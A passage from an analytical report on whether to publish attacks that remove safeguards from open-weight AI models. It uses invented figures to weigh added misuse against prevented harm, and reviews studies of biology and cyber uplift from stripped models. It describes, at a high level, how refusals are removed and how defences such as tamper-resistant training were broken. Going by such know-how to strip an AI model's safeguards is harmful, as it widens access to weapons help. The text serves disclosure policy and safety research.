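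Claims have also become more modest, though unevenly. O'Brien and colleagues say in their summary that filtering needs other defences alongside it, and Russinovich says his method is not a universal barrier. But O'Brien's title still says that filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards", and Rosati's team overstates its result before qualifying it. Evidence that a safeguard fails is usually enough to correct a claim about it. Attack code would have mattered more if the TAR and RepNoise teams had denied the results, but they were helping Qi's team check them.

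New kinds of defence depend more on the details of attacks. Russinovich decided against unlearning because researchers had shown that the knowledge could be recovered, and that finding alone would have been enough. But he could not have trained a model to respond to the removal of its refusals without knowing how attackers remove them. He took the method from the 2024 paper on the pattern that controls refusals, and its mathematics was enough for him to simulate the attack. TAR also simulates attacks during training. Designers of such defences need the attack method but can write the software themselves, and a researcher who knows who they are could send them the method privately.

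No published attack has yet led to a safeguard that clearly holds. Filtering has the best claim to be one, but that claim is now in dispute. *Fool's Gold* reports that two further papers broke TAR in 2026. The problem may be very hard, in which case attacks have been useful mainly for stopping people from relying on weak protection. The finding that a safeguard fails is enough to provide that benefit.

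What designers learn from published attacks will help only with models that developers have yet to release, while the attack code keeps working on every old copy. When the TAR team replaced its flawed model, people who had already downloaded the first version still had the flawed copy. Developers who adopt filtering have to train a new model, and those who adopt deception have to add it before any unprotected version is public.

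## Weighing a release by attackers' skill and the model's danger

A researcher with a working attack has to compare the misuse that publication would add with the harm it would prevent. Both are hard to measure, but a rough calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Zhang argues that people who assess the misuse of AI models routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and that they should write them down before testing, as medical researchers register their plan of analysis before a trial. A researcher deciding what to publish can do the same.

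### How many people each rung reaches

For each attacker tier, multiply the number of people by the rise in their chance of success and by the harm that each person able to attack would do. Then add up the tiers:

added harm = Σ n × (p − p₀) × h

Here n is the number of would-be misusers in a tier, p is the chance that one of them can remove the safeguard after publication, p₀ is that chance if the researcher stays silent, and h is the average harm a person does once able to attack.

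All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 novices, 500 skilled hobbyists and 20 experts want to misuse a protected model, and each one who succeeds does one unit of harm.

| Rung (invented figures) | Novice's chance | Hobbyist's chance | Expert's chance | People able to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 26 |
| Finding | 0 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 38 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 169 |
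| Attack code | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1,420 |
| Stripped model | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 9,520 |

The recipe, for instance, gives 500 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.95 = 169 people. Compared with publishing nothing, publishing the finding adds 12 people, the recipe 143, the code 1,394 and the stripped model 9,494.

Publishing the code adds 1,251 people to those the recipe alone would reach, and 1,000 of them are novices. The result therefore depends heavily on a novice's chance of getting published code to work, which is the hardest figure to estimate. The code would reach 520 people in all if that chance were 1 per cent instead of 10, and 3,420 if it were 30 per cent. The surge in stripped models after the one-command tool came out suggests that packaging matters, but doesn't show how likely the average novice is to succeed.

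Skilled people may also do more damage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a novice does 1 unit of harm, a hobbyist 10 and an expert 100. Compared with publishing nothing, releasing the recipe then adds 1,700 units of harm and releasing the code adds 5,300. The code now adds about three times as much harm as the recipe, down from nearly ten times before. Withholding only the code is therefore less useful if the main worry is a few capable people.

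Publishing new attack code adds fewer attackers if an easy public method already works on the model. Suppose that method gives novices a 0.09 chance of success, hobbyists 0.78 and experts 1. Then 1,310 people can attack the model before the researcher publishes, and the new code adds only 110.

### What publication has to prevent

Now suppose another developer is about to release a more dangerous model, wrongly believing that the same safeguard will protect it. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that 1,420 people could attack the new model and each would do 10 units of harm, so the release would cause 14,200 units. Publishing the attack might persuade the developer not to release the model.

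A level of disclosure breaks even when the harm it adds equals 14,200 multiplied by its chance of preventing the release. The break-even chance is 143 ÷ 14,200, or about 1 per cent, for the recipe and 9.8 per cent for the code. A researcher who already plans to publish the recipe should add the code only if doing so raises the chance of preventing the release by at least 8.8 percentage points. If the recipe alone had a 30 per cent chance of stopping the release, adding the code would have to raise that chance to almost 39 per cent.

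That is a large benefit to expect from the code, since the finding alone was usually enough to correct claims about earlier safeguards. The code might add that much if the developer insists that nobody can reproduce the result. Where an easy public method already works, the code needs to add only 0.8 points.

A researcher can also publish the finding and send the code privately to the developer and an independent checker. If nothing leaks, this adds only the finding's 12 units of harm. To justify its extra harm, public code would then have to be 9.7 percentage points more likely than this combination to stop the release, and the developer would have the code either way.

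The calculation so far assumes that 1,420 people could attack the new model whatever the researcher does. This assumption is reasonable for a variation on a familiar attack, but less so for an attack based on a rare idea. If nobody else would publish the idea, the researcher's choice also determines how many people can attack the new model.

If nothing is disclosed, 26 people could attack each model, causing 26 units of harm with the old one and 260 with the new one, or 286 in all. Publishing the code would cause 1,420 units through the old model alone, so it would do more harm than silence even if it always stopped the new release. To do no more harm than silence, publishing the recipe would have to stop the new release 93 per cent of the time, and publishing the finding 35 per cent of the time. In this case, a private warning to the developer is by far the safest first step.

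### How much a stripped model adds

The calculation has used invented values for h, the harm per person able to attack. The real value of h depends on what a stripped model lets someone do that they couldn't do with other models, a search engine or a library, and on how well society can resist the attack. Tse and colleagues consider society's resistance along with a model's abilities, its likely misusers and the setting in which people use it.

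For cyberattacks, removing safeguards from current open-weight models seems to add little, because the models seldom refuse. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss never refused in their hacking tests, and that extra training on hacking barely improved its scores. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also met little resistance from two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4-Pro refused occasionally but complied after the request was repeated a few times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to help build a working exploit.

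The models can still be dangerous. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 test of the later GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight models*. The model turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. But that danger comes mainly from releasing the model, and a paper on removing its refusals would add little.

Refusals matter more in biology. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals and trained it further, it scored above 20 per cent, their estimate of expert performance. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

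The results were less alarming when compared with the models people already had. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. In tests run with SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But they used a small set of training examples and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model.

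### The biology trial

Scores on written questions don't show whether someone can do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested laboratory work directly with 153 people who had little or no experience of it. Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

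Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. At growing cells, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

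So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks. The plausible range was 0.69 to 2.35.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the invented example. If all 1,000 novices who could use the published code attempted the same laboratory work, and 6.6 per cent would have succeeded without AI, 1.32 times as many successes would mean about 21 more. The plausible range is from about 20 fewer to 89 more, so most of the 1,000 would fail in any case.

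The trial gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real misuser would have to obtain. It also compared having AI with having none. An ordinary chatbot will probably already help with the routine steps, in which case removing a safeguard adds less than the difference the trial measured.

But the participants were novices with four hours of training in using general-purpose models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model, since experts can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

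The models have also improved. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it scored above every human expert on tests of biological knowledge. The model's results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. High scores on written tests did not lead to much laboratory success in the 2025 trial, so it is unclear how much more a novice would achieve with GPT-5.5.

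### How soon open-weight models catch up

GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so h depends on how soon an open-weight model can match it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks, and counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

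Epoch AI says the true gap may be longer, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the LessWrong forum, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. The gap also varies by subject. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for cyberattacks in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

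Even the longer estimates mean that the evidence from the 2025 trial now applies to models people can download. Of the models the participants used, GPT-5 scored highest on Epoch AI's index, at 150.0. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. The scores are too close to show which model is stronger, and the index doesn't measure biology specifically. But a person who strips the safeguards from Kimi K2.6 now probably has AI help roughly comparable to the best in the trial. Next year's open-weight models will probably be closer to GPT-5.5, for which no comparable trial exists.

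### A small chat model and a near-frontier model

The same attack code can be almost harmless for one model and dangerous for another. A small chat model with ordinary refusal training is at the low-risk extreme. Copies of similar models with the refusal training removed are easy to find, and the model can provide little information that would help someone cause serious harm. Suppose h is 0.01.

At the other extreme is a near-frontier model that is more capable than any other open-weight model when it is released. Its developer has trained it to lack weapons knowledge and has released it only in that form. Suppose h is 10.

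The table shows how likely each rung would have to be to prevent the mistaken release in order to do as well as silence. The loss from that release is still 14,200 units.

| Rung (invented figures) | Small chat model, h = 0.01 | First example, h = 1 | Near-frontier model, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Under 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Recipe | 0.01% | 1.0% | 10% |
| Attack code | 0.1% | 9.8% | 98% |
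| Stripped model | 0.7% | 67% | Cannot break even |

For the small model, almost any benefit justifies publishing the code, but for the near-frontier model, publishing it is justified only if it is almost certain to prevent the other release. In all three cases, a 1 per cent chance of preventing that release is enough to justify publishing the finding.

Before using a high value for the near-frontier model, a researcher should check whether it really lacks the knowledge. Several of gpt-oss's biology training datasets contained about half the usual material. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose training data had not been cut this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. If the knowledge is still there, an attacker can get all of it by removing only the refusals, and the older public methods may be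 enough to do that.

If the model really lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable training material as well as code. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably required more expertise than a novice has. A researcher who publishes the code for such an attack but withholds the training material may therefore enable far fewer novices than the example assumes.

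The harm from the attack also depends on which other models attackers can use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, with its safeguards intact, answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models and found that the share of dangerous biology questions they refused ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The open-weight models did poorly. Breaking a better-protected model adds little harm when an equally capable one will answer the same questions.

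That advantage may also be temporary. If the protected model matches the best closed models and open-weight rivals catch up about four months later, the advantage lasts only about four months. A team that withholds its code for that long, then checks what the rivals can do before releasing it, may avoid most of the added harm.

However, this reasoning is based only on the danger that each release adds to what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this marginal risk and warns that small increases can add up. If each of ten successive models is 5 per cent more dangerous than the one before, each step looks minor, but together they raise the danger by 63 per cent. Wallace and colleagues, who relied on the comparison with existing models, also say that developers should consider the absolute level of risk.

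### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts each able person once, but people can attack repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to have a 75 per cent chance of solving a typical professional-level hacking challenge. That many attempts may be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. In biology, each attempt can take weeks. The value of h should therefore be higher where attempts take little time and money and are hard to detect.

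The calculation also assumes that everyone can attack on the day of publication. In practice, methods spread slowly. For example, 17 months passed between the paper on refusals and the one-command tool. This delay gives developers and governments time to respond, so the same number of attackers may do less harm if they arrive later.

Sharing has the opposite effect. If each able person has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of uploading a stripped model for everyone else, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, where N is the number of able people. That chance is 23 per cent if nothing is published, 82 per cent if the recipe is published and almost 100 per cent if the code is. Once a stripped model is online, 9,520 people can use it, so the expected number of able people becomes about 2,200 with nothing published, 7,800 with the recipe and 9,500 with the code.

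If people also shared copies of the new model, the mistaken release would cause 95,200 units of harm. To justify publishing the recipe, it would then need a 5.9 per cent chance of preventing the release, up from 1 per cent. Adding the code would need to raise that chance by only 1.8 points, down from 8.8, because the recipe would already have given most people access. Where sharing is common, the decision to publish the method at all matters more than the decision to add the code.

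The calculation also omits scientific value, which Shevlane and Dafoe left out of their analysis too. A researcher could add an estimate of it to the other side of the comparison, but there is no obvious way to convert it into units of avoided harm.

The calculation's largest omission is uncertainty about rare catastrophes. An average harm of 1 unit per able person could mean that everyone does a little harm, or that 1 person in 10,000 causes a disaster of 10,000 units and the rest do nothing. In the second case, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.3 per cent under silence, 1.7 per cent with the recipe, 13 per cent with the code and 61 per cent with the stripped model. Someone who thinks avoiding a disaster matters more than the average could oppose releasing the code even where the calculation favours it.

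Nobody knows the real proportion. If it were 1 in 100,000, the code would bring a 1.4 per cent chance of disaster, and if it were 1 in 1,000, about 76 per cent. Testing the model cannot determine the proportion, because tests measure what the model can do, not how many people would use it to cause a disaster. Tests may not establish what the model can do either. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.
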